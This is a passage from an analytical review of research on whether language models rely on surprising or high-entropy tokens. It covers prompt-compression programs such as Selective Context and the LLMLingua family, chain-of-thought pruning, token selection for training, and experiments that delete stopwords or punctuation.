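A real experiment would need many names and problems, and a finer measure of change, such as the drop in the probability of the original answer. Rare names also tend to have more tokens, so we should either match the names by token count or score each name as a whole.

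Changing the name changes its frequency as well as its surprisal. To keep frequency constant, we could use "Xanthippe" throughout and make it predictable in some versions by first mentioning Socrates and his wife. But this might also make the name redundant, because the model might then be able to answer "Who had the apples?" without it. We would need to delete the name and check whether the model could still answer.

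## Does keeping the surprising words keep what a model needs?

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, and long prompts take longer to process, so engineers often use programs to shorten them. Several well-known programs delete the words that a small language model finds easy to predict and send the rest to a larger model. This is a practical test of whether models rely mainly on surprising words, because if they do, deleting the predictable ones should hardly change their answers.

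### Rarity in search

Weighting words by rarity is older than language models. In *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, Spärck Jones (1972) studied searches of three document collections. The simplest method ranked documents by how many words they shared with the request. She gave more weight to shared words that appeared in fewer documents. In a collection of 200 documents, a word found in 90 had a weight of 2, and a word found in 3 had a weight of 7. This weighting improved the results substantially in all three collections.

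Her weight became known as inverse document frequency. In its usual form it is

weight = log₂ (N / n)

where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. This is the surprisal of finding the word in a document chosen at random.

Common words still mattered for finding relevant documents. When Spärck Jones deleted the most frequent words from the requests, the highest share of relevant documents that a search could find fell by at least 30%, and in one collection from 75% to 25%. About half the words in a typical request were very common, and many relevant documents matched the request only on those words.

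Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, argues that Shannon's theory can't explain why the weight works. If surprisal made a word important, every rare word in a document would count, whether or not anybody had searched for it. His own explanation starts from relevance. Let p be the probability that a relevant document contains a word, and q the probability that an irrelevant one does. The best weight, under some simplifying assumptions, is

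weight = log₂ [p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

Before a search, nobody knows which documents are relevant. We can assume p is 1/2 for every word in the request and estimate q from the whole collection, since nearly all of it is irrelevant. The weight then becomes log₂ [(N − n) / n], which for a rare word is almost the same as inverse document frequency. Words outside the request get a weight of 0.

Rarity works here because p, the probability that a word appears in a relevant document, is assumed to be the same for every word in the request. The words then differ only in how often they appear elsewhere, so the rarest is the best evidence. The person who typed the request has already picked out the words that matter, but nobody has done this for a program that shortens a prompt by surprisal alone.

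### Deleting what a small model can predict

*Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program called Selective Context. A small model calculates the surprisal of each token from the text before it. The program then groups the tokens into phrases, adds up the surprisals in each phrase, and deletes the phrases with the lowest totals. A larger model reads what is left. Because the scores are sums, longer phrases tend to score higher and are more likely to be kept. In one example, the program deleted half the phrases but kept 57% of the tokens.

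The argument for this method is that language is redundant, so little is lost by deleting a phrase that a reader can predict from the rest of the text. Li and colleagues add that a model may already know the information in the text. In their example, a passage describes researchers building larger models on the assumption that more parameters will improve performance. With that last clause deleted, a model can still name the assumption when asked. The opposite claim would have been more surprising, and so more likely to be kept. The best case for surprisal is that it keeps the parts of a text that differ from what the reader would have assumed.

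Surprisal also helps remove repetition. A repeated instruction is easier to predict the second time, so a program that used surprisal would tend to delete only one copy. Selective Context loses much of this advantage because it scores each sentence separately, which makes a repeated sentence score as high as the original. Li and colleagues chose this method because they noticed that models assign lower surprisal to later parts of a text.

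The argument from redundancy has two gaps. One is that a word can be more predictable than its neighbours and still be hard to guess. Suppose a small model gives "15" a probability of 1/16 in the apple problem. Its surprisal is only 4 bits, compared with 13 for "Xanthippe", so the number would be removed first. But somebody who had to guess the missing number from the same predictions would be right only one time in sixteen, because it is easy to predict that a number comes next but not which one.

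The other gap is that nothing in a shortened prompt shows the larger model where words were deleted. In Shannon's setting, the receiver can reverse the code and recover the whole message, but a shortened prompt has no such code. Deleting "not" from "did not sell 6 of them" leaves text that reads normally but means the opposite.

Li and colleagues tested seven models on news articles, scientific papers and conversations. They report that halving the text reduced memory use by 36% and time by 32%, although memory fell by only 20% in the one example they give figures for. To judge quality, they compared each answer with the one the same model gave after reading the full text. Their main measure was BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. The score was 0.900 with half the text removed.

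Deleting half the text at random still gave 0.873, so most of the similarity doesn't depend on which words are kept. Li and colleagues also say that Selective Context does better after deleting 50% of a text than random deletion does after deleting 20%. Its BERTScore is slightly higher, at 0.900 to 0.899, but random deletion scores higher on every measure of word overlap in the same comparison. When both methods deleted the same amount, Selective Context beat random deletion on all of these measures, so surprisal is a better guide than chance to what to keep.

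### Protecting the question

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, adopt the inference openly: "we consider tokens with higher perplexity to be more influential". Their program is for prompts that contain an instruction, some worked examples and a question. It has three main steps:

1. Set aside enough room for about 85% of the instruction and 90% of the question, and leave the rest for the examples.
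2. Choose whole examples, starting with the one that has the highest perplexity, until they fill twice the room available.
3. Go through the remaining text in segments of 100 tokens and delete the most predictable tokens in each.

In the last step, the small model predicts each segment from the *shortened* version of the text before it. This matters because a word may be predictable only from an earlier word that the program has already deleted. The researchers also train the small model on text from the larger one to bring the two models' predictions closer together.

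Jiang and colleagues report shortening prompts by a factor of up to 20 with little loss of performance. But this result doesn't test surprisal alone, because the first step protects the parts of the prompt that matter most. If a prompt with 50 tokens of instruction, 900 of examples and 50 of question is cut to 200, the instruction and question together keep about 88 tokens. That leaves 112 for the examples, or an eighth of their original length. Jiang and colleagues base this unequal treatment on relevance, not surprisal. They note that the instruction and question directly affect the result, while several examples may repeat each other.

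The scoring model can also be very small. One version of LLMLingua uses GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, according to *Prompt Compression in the Wild* (Kummer et al., 2026). In the Pythia models discussed earlier, surprisal followed word frequency more closely in smaller models, so a program that scores words with such a small model may partly be deleting common words regardless of context.

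### Making the score depend on the question

Many prompts consist of a question and a pile of documents, only one of which contains the answer. Surprisal alone is a poor guide to which words to keep in these prompts. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *LongLLMLingua* that on one such test, NaturalQuestions, prompts shortened by Selective Context or LLMLingua could produce worse answers than prompts with no documents. Irrelevant documents are full of unusual names and details, which these programs keep because they are surprising.

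LongLLMLingua instead scores each token by how much the question changes its surprisal:

score = surprisal given the preceding text − surprisal given the question and the preceding text

Suppose an unusual name has 12 bits of surprisal without the question and 5 bits with it. Its score is the difference, 7. A name in an irrelevant document might have 12 bits either way and score 0. The researchers write this score as a difference between perplexities and describe it as equivalent to pointwise mutual information, which is true if we take logarithms first. When they plotted ordinary perplexities across a set of documents, they saw no clear pattern, but high values of the new score clustered near the document with the answer.

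The score may rank the answer below words that merely repeat the question, because a question raises the probability of its own words most. "Who had the apples?" makes "apples" much more likely in the text that follows, but makes the answer, "Xanthippe", hardly any more likely. LongLLMLingua partly avoids this problem by first ranking whole documents by how probable they make the question, then deleting less from the highest-ranked ones. An answer in one of those documents can survive even if its own score is low.

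With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the program improved performance on NaturalQuestions by up to 21.4% while using about a quarter of the tokens. The shortened prompts did better than the originals because irrelevant text can distract a model. Some of the gain may come from another step, which moves the most relevant documents to positions where models use them best.

Even relevant names can lose some of their tokens. In one example, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" became "Wilhelmgen", and the model answered "Wilhelmgen". As with "Xanthippe", parts of a rare name can be easy to predict from the rest, so a program that works token by token may delete them. LongLLMLingua restores such names afterwards by looking up the original text.

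### Replacing surprisal with a classifier

Scoring by question means that a program must shorten the same document again for every new question. In *LLMLingua-2*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted a method that would work without knowing the question. They abandoned surprisal because it depends only on the text before a word, although later text may show that the word matters, and because it was not designed to measure what a shortened prompt needs to keep.

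They asked GPT-4 to shorten meeting transcripts by deleting unimportant words, without changing or reordering the rest. This gave them a label for every word, "preserve" or "discard". They then trained a small model to predict each word's label from the text on both sides of it. To shorten a new prompt, the program keeps the words with the highest predicted probability of "preserve".

The table shows how well GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions about meetings after reading each version of the transcripts.

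| Version | Average tokens | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 3,003 | 87.8% |
| Selective Context | 1,222 | 66.3% |
| LLMLingua | 1,176 | 67.5% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 970 | 86.9% |

Nearly everything the model needed could fit into a third of the tokens, but selecting tokens by surprisal did not keep it. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier, because Pan and colleagues trained it on transcripts from the same collection. The classifier's labels also record what GPT-4 judged important, which may differ from what another model relies on. Still, a 19-point gap is strong evidence that selecting by surprisal kept the wrong words.

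### The perplexity paradox

*The Perplexity Paradox* (Johnson, 2026) offers an explanation of where surprisal goes wrong. Code seemed to survive shortening better than mathematics problems. In one comparison, with 30% of the tokens left, code kept 70% of its quality score, while mathematical and other reasoning problems kept only 10%. Johnson's explanation is that Python keywords such as "def" have high surprisal for a model trained mostly on ordinary prose, so shortening programs keep them, while numbers in sentences like "The farmer has 15 apples" have low surprisal, so the programs delete them.

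The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Johnson calculated the perplexity of 723 tokens and found that the average for Python keywords was 79 times the average for content words such as "farmer", while the average for numbers was 0.79 times that for content words. For a single token, a ratio of 0.79 would be a difference of a third of a bit, which is very little to explain why a program would delete one word and keep another.

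The averages are also unreliable. Perplexity rises exponentially with surprisal, so one very improbable token can outweigh all the others. The standard deviation limits how evenly each total can be spread across tokens. From this limit and Johnson's figures, we calculated the smallest share of each total that the largest token could have contributed, shown in the last column of this table.

| Type of token | Number | Mean perplexity | Share from one token |
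|---|---|---|---|
| Python keywords | 46 | 928,636 | at least 94% |
| Content words | 105 | 11,697 | at least 81% |
| Numbers | 54 | 9,195 | at least 76% |

The comparison is therefore mostly between one extreme keyword, one extreme content word and one extreme number. A different sample could easily reverse the order. The mean or median surprisal would have been a much better measure. The figure for numbers also includes numbers from code, although the hypothesis is about those in mathematics problems.

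Johnson doesn't report how many numbers the program deleted, which would have been the most direct evidence. The deleted tokens had an average perplexity of 2.03. Since perplexity can't be less than 1, at most 7% of them could have had a perplexity of 16 or more, so most were fairly easy to guess. The program also appears to have been LLMLingua-2, which doesn't calculate surprisal. Johnson planned a comparison with LLMLingua and Selective Context but gives only predictions for it.

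A second experiment gives more convincing evidence of what models rely on. Johnson shortened programming problems to between 30% and 50% of their length, and the model solved 13 of 244 (5.3%). With the function signatures put back (the lines that give each function's name and inputs, such as "def add(a, b)"), it solved 96 (39.3%). Errors caused by undefined names fell from 86.1% to 6.1%. The automatic tests call each function by name, so a correct function fails if its name is wrong.

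This is a good intervention, but it fits badly with the proposed mechanism. If programs keep code syntax because it is surprising, the signatures should have survived. Perhaps "def" survived and the function name after it didn't, since the names in Johnson's sample had about the same average perplexity as ordinary words. The program would then have kept a keyword that any model writing Python could supply for itself, while deleting the name, which the model couldn't supply.

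Some prompts may also never have had a signature. A companion paper, *Compression Method Matters* (Johnson, 2026), shows the template for problems from MBPP, a collection of simple Python exercises. The template describes the task in words without naming the function. If the signature experiment used the same template, adding the signatures gave the model information that the original prompts lacked.

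The difference between code and mathematics may not be stable either. On MBPP, the pass rate fell steadily from 54.7% with the full prompt to 32.3% with 60% of it and 3.7% with 30%. The last figure is only 7% of the original performance, whereas code kept 70% at the same length in the other comparison.

### Savings depend on the answer too

Shortening a prompt saves little if the model then writes a longer answer, because output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) found that shortening inputs raised total cost by up to about 15% on average across five benchmarks. In Johnson's companion paper, keeping only the first 30% of each MBPP prompt left little more than "Write a Python function to solve", and the average answer from DeepSeek's model grew from 18 tokens to about 1,020, just under the limit.

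Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, ran a preregistered trial, meaning they published their hypotheses and plans before collecting data. They randomly assigned 1,199 real instructions for AI agents to six groups before sending them to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They left the instructions in one group whole and cut those in three others to 80%, 50% or 20% of their text. In the last two groups, they cut some parts of each instruction more than others. One method based the cuts on the entropy of the letters in each passage, and the other kept more of the end of the instruction.

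The trial is sometimes relevant to surprisal only by analogy, because the program just cut text to length, and even the entropy group used character counts rather than a language model's predictions. Of the 1,199 requests, 841 failed, mainly because the account ran out of credit. Of the 358 that succeeded, 77% came from the shortest third of the instructions, which have the least to gain from shortening.

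Among those, keeping half the text reduced the average cost by 27.9%, while keeping a fifth raised it by 1.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. About 96% of the saving from keeping half came from shorter answers and 4% from shorter prompts. The model may have answered more concisely, or it may have done less of what the full instruction asked. The researchers aimed for a 30% saving with an average similarity of at least 0.85 to the answers from full instructions. No group met that target, and average similarities ranged from 0.62 to 0.76.

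### Which tasks tolerate it?

Summarization still works fairly well when surprisal determines which words are kept, because a long article usually makes its main points more than once and many different summaries of it are acceptable. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Selective Context deleted the background from a paper on self-driving cars. The summary omitted it too, but when the researchers asked about the background, the model inferred the general subject from the remaining text. Reconstructing the original text was the hardest of their four tasks because it requires all the details.

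When half the text was removed, GPT-3.5 declined to answer 4 of 200 questions about it, and when 80% was removed, it declined 27. A text may contain many clues for answering a question about its general subject, but only one for a question about a date.

Deletions are more likely to cause errors in calculations and code. A word problem normally gives each number once, no other number can replace it, and a small model may assign it lower surprisal than an irrelevant name. *Entropy Gate* (2026) describes a program that deletes low-entropy text but has a separate rule to protect mathematical expressions. With this rule, it halved the length of a mathematics question without changing the result. The tests are weak evidence of how well the method works, because they covered only 11 questions and short prompts passed through unchanged. But the rule addresses the right problem, because it keeps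 numbers for their role in the question, however predictable they are. The program could still lose a function's name when the name was attached to punctuation, which lowered its score.

A company that uses a prompt thousands of times can score its parts more directly, by deleting each one and running the large model on a sample of cases. This takes too much compute for a prompt used only once, which is why a score that needs less, such as surprisal, is attractive.

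## In a chain of reasoning, are the uncertain steps the important ones?

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so much of the text these models read is their own. People who want to shorten these chains have mostly judged the parts by entropy, which measures how unsure the model was before it chose a token, instead of surprisal, which measures how unlikely the chosen token was.

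Papers on this question have reached opposite conclusions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes high-entropy tokens as forks that determine where the reasoning goes. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that low-entropy steps are redundant and that most can be dropped. *PEAR* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports dropping the high-entropy tokens instead and concludes that they were mostly noise.

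### Forking tokens

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and calculated the entropy at more than a million positions. The model gave one token nearly all the probability at about half of these positions, and only a fifth had an entropy above about 1 bit. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since", which start a new line of thought or connect it to the last one. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. The researchers call high-entropy tokens forking tokens, although the same word can be a fork in one place and not in another.

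To test this idea, they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same change in temperature has very different effects at the two kinds of position. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens:

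| Normal probabilities | Temperature halved | Temperature doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 69% and 31% | 55% and 45% |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 99.9999% and 0.0001% | 96.9% and 3.1% |

Halving the temperature barely changes the probabilities at the predictable position, so it could have done little harm there. Doubling it makes the unlikely token about 30 times more likely, and in a chain with thousands of such positions, the model will soon write a wrong digit. The resulting nonsense is evidence that the predictable tokens have to be right, so they are also important in a sense.

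### Dropping steps and dropping tokens

Li and colleagues split a chain into steps at the blank lines and add up the entropies of the tokens in each step. They prove that this total is an upper limit on how much information the step provides about the answer, on average, to somebody who already has all the other steps. This is another ceiling on association, so a high total doesn't show that a step matters, and the model may still need a step with a low total. For example, after "17 × 19 =" a good model is nearly certain of "323", so the result has almost no entropy. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver, who already knows all of mathematics, would learn nothing from that result, but a model that had to answer without it might get the multiplication wrong.

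Li and colleagues replaced some steps with a marker and had DeepSeek-R1-7B answer from the rest. On 50 problems, they could remove 80% of the steps without losing accuracy if they started with the lowest-entropy steps. When they removed steps at random, accuracy began to fall at 40%. When they started with the highest-entropy steps, it fell immediately.

But the low-entropy steps tended to be short, so the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40% of the tokens. Removing a random 40% of the steps also removes about 40% of the tokens. The low-entropy and random methods therefore began to fail after removing about the same share of tokens.

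The results on harder problems are mixed. With 80% of the steps removed, DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 58.6% on AIME 2024 and from 58.6% to 51.7% on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 79.3% to 81.5% on AIME 2024. Each test has only 30 problems, so each drop amounts to two problems and could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also tried removing the lowest-entropy tokens one by one instead of in whole steps, and accuracy dropped sharply once 20% of the tokens were gone. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who kept the lowest-entropy tokens and removed the others. Qwen3-4B answered as accurately as before or slightly better with 80% or 60% of the tokens left, but its accuracy fell steeply with 40% or less.

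Huang and colleagues' result is compatible with the idea of forks. A word like "however" may set the direction of the reasoning when the model writes it, but once the rest of the reasoning is written, the model may no longer need the word. Their result isn't good evidence that high-entropy tokens are especially dispensable, though, because they didn't try removing the same number of tokens at random. They also tested only mathematics.

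### Random selection as a control

Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (July 2026) made the missing comparison in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. They used six models, two sizes each of gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The tasks were three years of AIME, a sample from the mathematics collection MATH-500, logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each model wrote up to eight chains for each question.

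The researchers ranked the sentences in a chain by average entropy and kept sentences from the top or bottom until they reached a fixed number of tokens. For the control, they picked sentences at random until they reached the same number. They put the chosen sentences back in their original order and made the model answer immediately. Because the token counts matched, no method gained an advantage from short sentences.

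When at least half of the chain was removed, keeping random sentences preserved 78–90% of gpt-oss-20b's full-chain accuracy on AIME 2025. Keeping high-entropy sentences preserved 60–89%, and keeping low-entropy sentences preserved 40–79%. Random selection probably works this well because long chains state their main results several times, so a random sample is likely to include most of them.

The other models and tasks gave less dramatic results. Candussio and colleagues averaged the share of accuracy preserved over all lengths, so a score of 1 means matching the full chain's accuracy throughout. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the two entropy rankings scored between 0.14 below and 0.03 above random selection. When at most 30% of the chain remained, low-entropy sentences beat random ones by up to 0.07 for the Qwen models on a few tasks. The paper's statement that entropy has no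 advantage in any setting is therefore slightly too strong, but the advantage is too small and irregular to rely on.

A random control matters whenever a text is redundant. Suppose a model still answers correctly after we delete the low-entropy half of its reasoning. If it also answers correctly after we delete a random half, these results show only that it didn't need the whole text, not that the low-entropy half was unimportant.

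The study has some limits. The researchers discarded chains still unfinished after 16,384 tokens, which probably removed many of the hardest problems. They also deleted sentences without leaving a marker, although Li and colleagues had found that a marker helps when much of the chain is missing.

### Why low entropy seemed to work in mathematics

Candussio and colleagues then selected individual tokens instead of sentences. On AIME, low-entropy tokens now beat random ones by 0.27 to 0.36 for both Qwen models and the smaller Gemma model, but not for gpt-oss-120b. The paper's AIME figures for the larger Gemma model seem to repeat those for sentences, probably by mistake. On the logic puzzles and science questions, most of the advantage disappeared.

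Their explanation is that low-entropy tokens include most of the numbers. When the next token must be a digit, a model has only ten options, and in the middle of a calculation it can usually predict which one comes next. Numbers also carry much of the content in mathematics. When the researchers kept low-entropy tokens but excluded numbers, Qwen3-4B solved almost none of the AIME problems at any length.

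Keeping only the numbers worked about as badly. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to find the smallest positive perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. It gave the correct answer, 27, when it saw only the lowest-entropy 10% of its chain, a jumble of digits, operators and occasional letters. It answered 729 when it saw only the numbers, or only the low-entropy tokens with the numbers removed. It seems to have needed both the digits and something to show what they referred to.

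These results also help evaluate Huang and colleagues' claim that removing high-entropy tokens can improve accuracy. Candussio and colleagues found that low-entropy tokens alone beat the full chain in only 2.5% of the combinations they tested, and never by a statistically significant margin.

### What patched numbers show

The researchers used activation patching, which copies a model's internal states from one run into another, to test whether keeping the numbers failed only because the surrounding text was missing. They ran each model on the full chain and saved its activations at every token. When the model later read a shortened chain, they replaced its activations at the remaining tokens with the saved ones.

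The table shows how much of the chain the models needed, on average, to keep 90% of their full accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Tokens kept | Text only | With patched activations |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | All of it | 9% |
| Low entropy | 47% | 22% |
| Random | 73% | 32% |
| Low entropy without numbers | All of it | 70% |
| High entropy | 93% | 78% |

The improvement in the first row came from the patched activations, since the text is the same in both columns and wasn't enough without patching. The row therefore doesn't show that a model needs only the numbers. A model computes its activations at each token from all the text before it, so the activations at a "9" late in the chain may record what the 9 counts, how the model got it, and that it is the final answer. Patching in the activations at the numbers thus restores much of the deleted reasoning.

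Patching helped random tokens too, for the same reason, but it didn't make every kind of token useful. Even with patching, line breaks and the ends of sentences did far worse than random tokens on AIME. On the logic puzzles, patched numbers did worse than patched random tokens for all six models. In mathematics, then, models may well keep useful intermediate results in their activations at number tokens, but this doesn't show which words they could do without.

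### Choosing a path and reaching the answer

Making the model answer immediately shows what helps it get from a finished chain to an answer. To find out which sentences steered the chain as the model wrote it, we have to let the model rewrite everything after a given sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did both in *Thought Anchors*, using a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

In the immediate test, the model had to stop reasoning and answer 100 times before each sentence and 100 times after it. A sentence scored highly if it changed the distribution of answers. Calculations scored highest.

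For the other test, they deleted the sentence and everything after it, then had the model continue from that point 100 times. They compared the final answers from the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original with those from 100 runs that kept the original. This time, sentences in which the model made a plan or doubted something it had written earlier scored highest, while calculations scored lower. This makes sense because a model that has already decided to multiply two numbers will usually do so even if we delete its first attempt.

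One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by assuming four binary digits for each 6, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three. Suppose the model then writes "Wait, is there a leading zero?" and, a little later, "20 − 1 = 19". The model might never have corrected its mistake without the question, but if the subtraction were missing, it would probably have done the same sum in the next sentence. If it had to answer immediately, though, the subtraction would be more useful than the question.

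A sentence can change the path only if the model might have written something else, so some uncertainty is necessary for this kind of importance, but it isn't sufficient. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus", the entropy is 1 bit, but the reasoning will probably continue the same way with either word. Bogdan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the new sentence to differ in meaning, whereas entropy can be as high for a choice between synonyms as for a choice between methods.

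The researchers also tried blocking the model's access to one sentence at a time while it processed the later ones. The correlation between the effects of blocking and rewriting was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some of the difference is noise, but the two tests also measure different things, because rewriting includes indirect effects that pass through other sentences.

These results come from 20 chains on ten problems, which the researchers chose because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. If the model always solved a problem, no sentence could score highly in the rewriting test, because the answer would be the same whatever the model wrote next.

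### Importance for training

Wang and colleagues' main evidence for forking tokens comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the tokens in its successful attempts more probable and those in its failures less probable. When they applied these changes only at the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, Qwen3-32B scored 63.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.8% after training on all positions. Qwen3-8B gained only half a point on average across six tests, but it did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of positions.

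This shows where training is worthwhile. It should be worthwhile at uncertain positions because, in the basic version of the calculation, the pressure to make a token more probable is proportional to 1 minus its current probability. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on a digit that already has a probability of 99.9%, even if the answer would be wrong without that digit.

High surprisal is not always better for training either. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, compare the surprisal of the chosen token with the entropy at its position:

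index = 1 − surprisal / entropy

A token that is exactly as surprising as expected scores 0. If the entropy is 2 bits, a token with 0.2 bits of surprisal scores 0.9 and one with 10 bits scores −4. The researchers trained only on tokens with scores in a band around 0, which leaves out very predictable and very surprising tokens. On three sizes of Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy by two to three percentage points compared with training on all tokens, and it also beat selecting tokens by entropy alone.

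Huang and colleagues discouraged uncertainty during training by reducing the reward for a correct answer when the reasoning before it had high entropy. Qwen3-4B then averaged 3,498 tokens per answer and 80.5% accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 7,596 tokens and 83.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The change cut the length of answers by more than half, but may have lowered accuracy.

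Distillation trains a small "student" model on reasoning written by a larger one, which raises a similar question about which parts of the text to keep. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) shortened such reasoning before training students on it. They scored words by entropy, by surprisal, or with LLMLingua-2, the classifier trained on GPT-4's choices, and aimed to delete the lowest-scoring 30%. The table shows what share of each kind of word they deleted.

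| Score | Mathematical symbols | Common function words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Surprisal | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 15% | 54% | 11% |

Symbols here include numbers, operators and logical words such as "if" and "therefore". Pruning by entropy or surprisal deleted about twice as many of them as LLMLingua-2 did, and about as many as we would expect from deleting 30% of all words at random. In one physics problem, both methods shortened "v₁ = 2 m/s" to "v₁ = m/s". The number was easy to predict because the question gave the speed, but the student needed to see where the calculation used it.

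With half of the words left, a Llama model trained on the surprisal version solved 33% of mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for LLMLingua-2 and 67% for the full text. When the researchers kept all the symbols and used surprisal to choose only among the other words, the model's score rose to 61%. Some of this gain may have come from keeping more text overall, but its size suggests that missing symbols were the main problem.

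Deleting whole steps did much less damage, whichever score Lyu and colleagues used. They argue that the scores agree on a "backbone" of essential steps, but the steps kept using entropy and LLMLingua-2 overlapped almost no more than chance would predict. When half of the steps were removed, 36% of those kept in either version were kept in both, compared with 33% for two random selections. With 30% removed, the overlap was 53%, compared with 54% by chance. The students still learned about equally well from both versions. Random steps might have worked as well too, but the researchers didn't test that.

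A text's value for training a student model can differ from its value to a model that reads it and answers. At test time, the student doesn't see the shortened reasoning and has to write its own, so it needs training examples that show how each step leads to the next, including steps that a reader of the finished chain could skip.

A score for choosing training text can also use the correct answer, which isn't available while a model is still working on a problem. In *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) measure how much a token's perplexity falls when the scoring model is given the question and the answer. LongLLMLingua does much the same with the question alone. An ordinary scoring model deleted necessary symbols, such as the 3 in "1/3", so they first trained theirs on reasoning from which DeepSeek-R1 had selected the essential tokens. A Qwen2.5-14B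 student trained on text with slightly more than half of the tokens left scored 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 53.6% for LLMLingua and 90.2% for the full text. It isn't clear how much of the improvement over LLMLingua came from using the answer and how much from teaching the scoring model to keep symbols.

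## Which predictable inputs do models rely on?

The numbers in a finished chain of reasoning are easy to predict, but models often can't answer without them. Other predictable inputs matter for different reasons. The word "not" matters because of its meaning. A full stop means very little, but a model may use its position to store information about the sentence before it. Some recent models solve more problems if they read a row of dots before answering.

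### Predictable words with content

Suppose that on medicine labels, "not" follows an opening "Do" 90% of the time. In "Do not exceed the stated dose", it then has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits. Removing "not" would reverse the instruction, so a model using the label to advise a patient should then give the opposite advice.

The word's surprisal is low only because other words rarely occur at that point, just as the smoke alarm's silence was almost certain only because fires are rare.

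Many predictable words are dispensable. If "the" also has a probability of 90% in "in the middle of the night", it has the same surprisal as "not", but the phrase is still clear without it.

### Three things that deletion removes

In every layer, a language model computes a set of activations, or state, at each token's position, and it can use these states when it processes later tokens. Deleting a token therefore removes its meaning, its states, and one position in which the model can compute. The model may rely on any of these three, so we need different tests to distinguish them.

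| What the model may rely on | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The token's identity | Put a different token in its place |
| The state at its position | Keep the token, but copy in its state from another prompt |
| The extra computation it allows | Delete it, and compare the result with putting a meaningless token in its place |

This fits the definition of reliance, which is always relative to a stated alternative. If a model gives one answer after any row of symbols and another after none, it relies on some symbols being there but not on which ones. Surprisal concerns only which token appears, because it compares a token with others that could have occupied the same position, not with leaving that position out.

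### Do models store context in small words?

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the earlier text we can recover from a single token's states. They combined the token's states from all layers and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Reconstruction worked best from prepositions, punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns and adjectives.

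Models may therefore use small words to collect information about a passage. But the trained copy is a kind of probe, so its success doesn't show that the model uses this information.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted small words and measured the effect on two tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy, with "stopwords" meaning common function words.

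| Deleted | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Stopwords | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so deleting stopwords removed more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The study did not compare this with deleting equally many other words, so it shows that the model needs some of its stopwords but not that it needs them more than other words. Stopwords make up a large share of English text, and I expect deleting as many nouns would do more damage.

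They also don't show that the model needs these words to store context. The researchers give only "the", "an" and "and" as examples of what they deleted, but many standard stopword lists include "not". If theirs did, some of the loss may come from questions whose meaning changed, such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" Some may also come from the unnatural text that deletion produces.

The GPT-4o version should avoid changing the meaning, and it lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by only 2.7 points. But on BABILong, it lowered the scores of two of the four models at least as much as deleting every stopword and punctuation mark did. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, fell from 36.6% to 30.8% with the GPT-4o version and to 32.2% when all stopwords and punctuation were deleted. Perhaps GPT-4o dropped some of the relevant facts while copying out such long texts.

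All four models are small, and larger ones may rely on these words less. LLMLingua-2 tends to delete function words first, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo answered questions about its shortened transcripts almost as well as about the full ones.

### What a full stop can carry

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained small models from the GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma families on logic exercises such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set some of the models' internal states to zero, one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary at a layer if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the states at the full stops and question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy held up when they zeroed all the other states.

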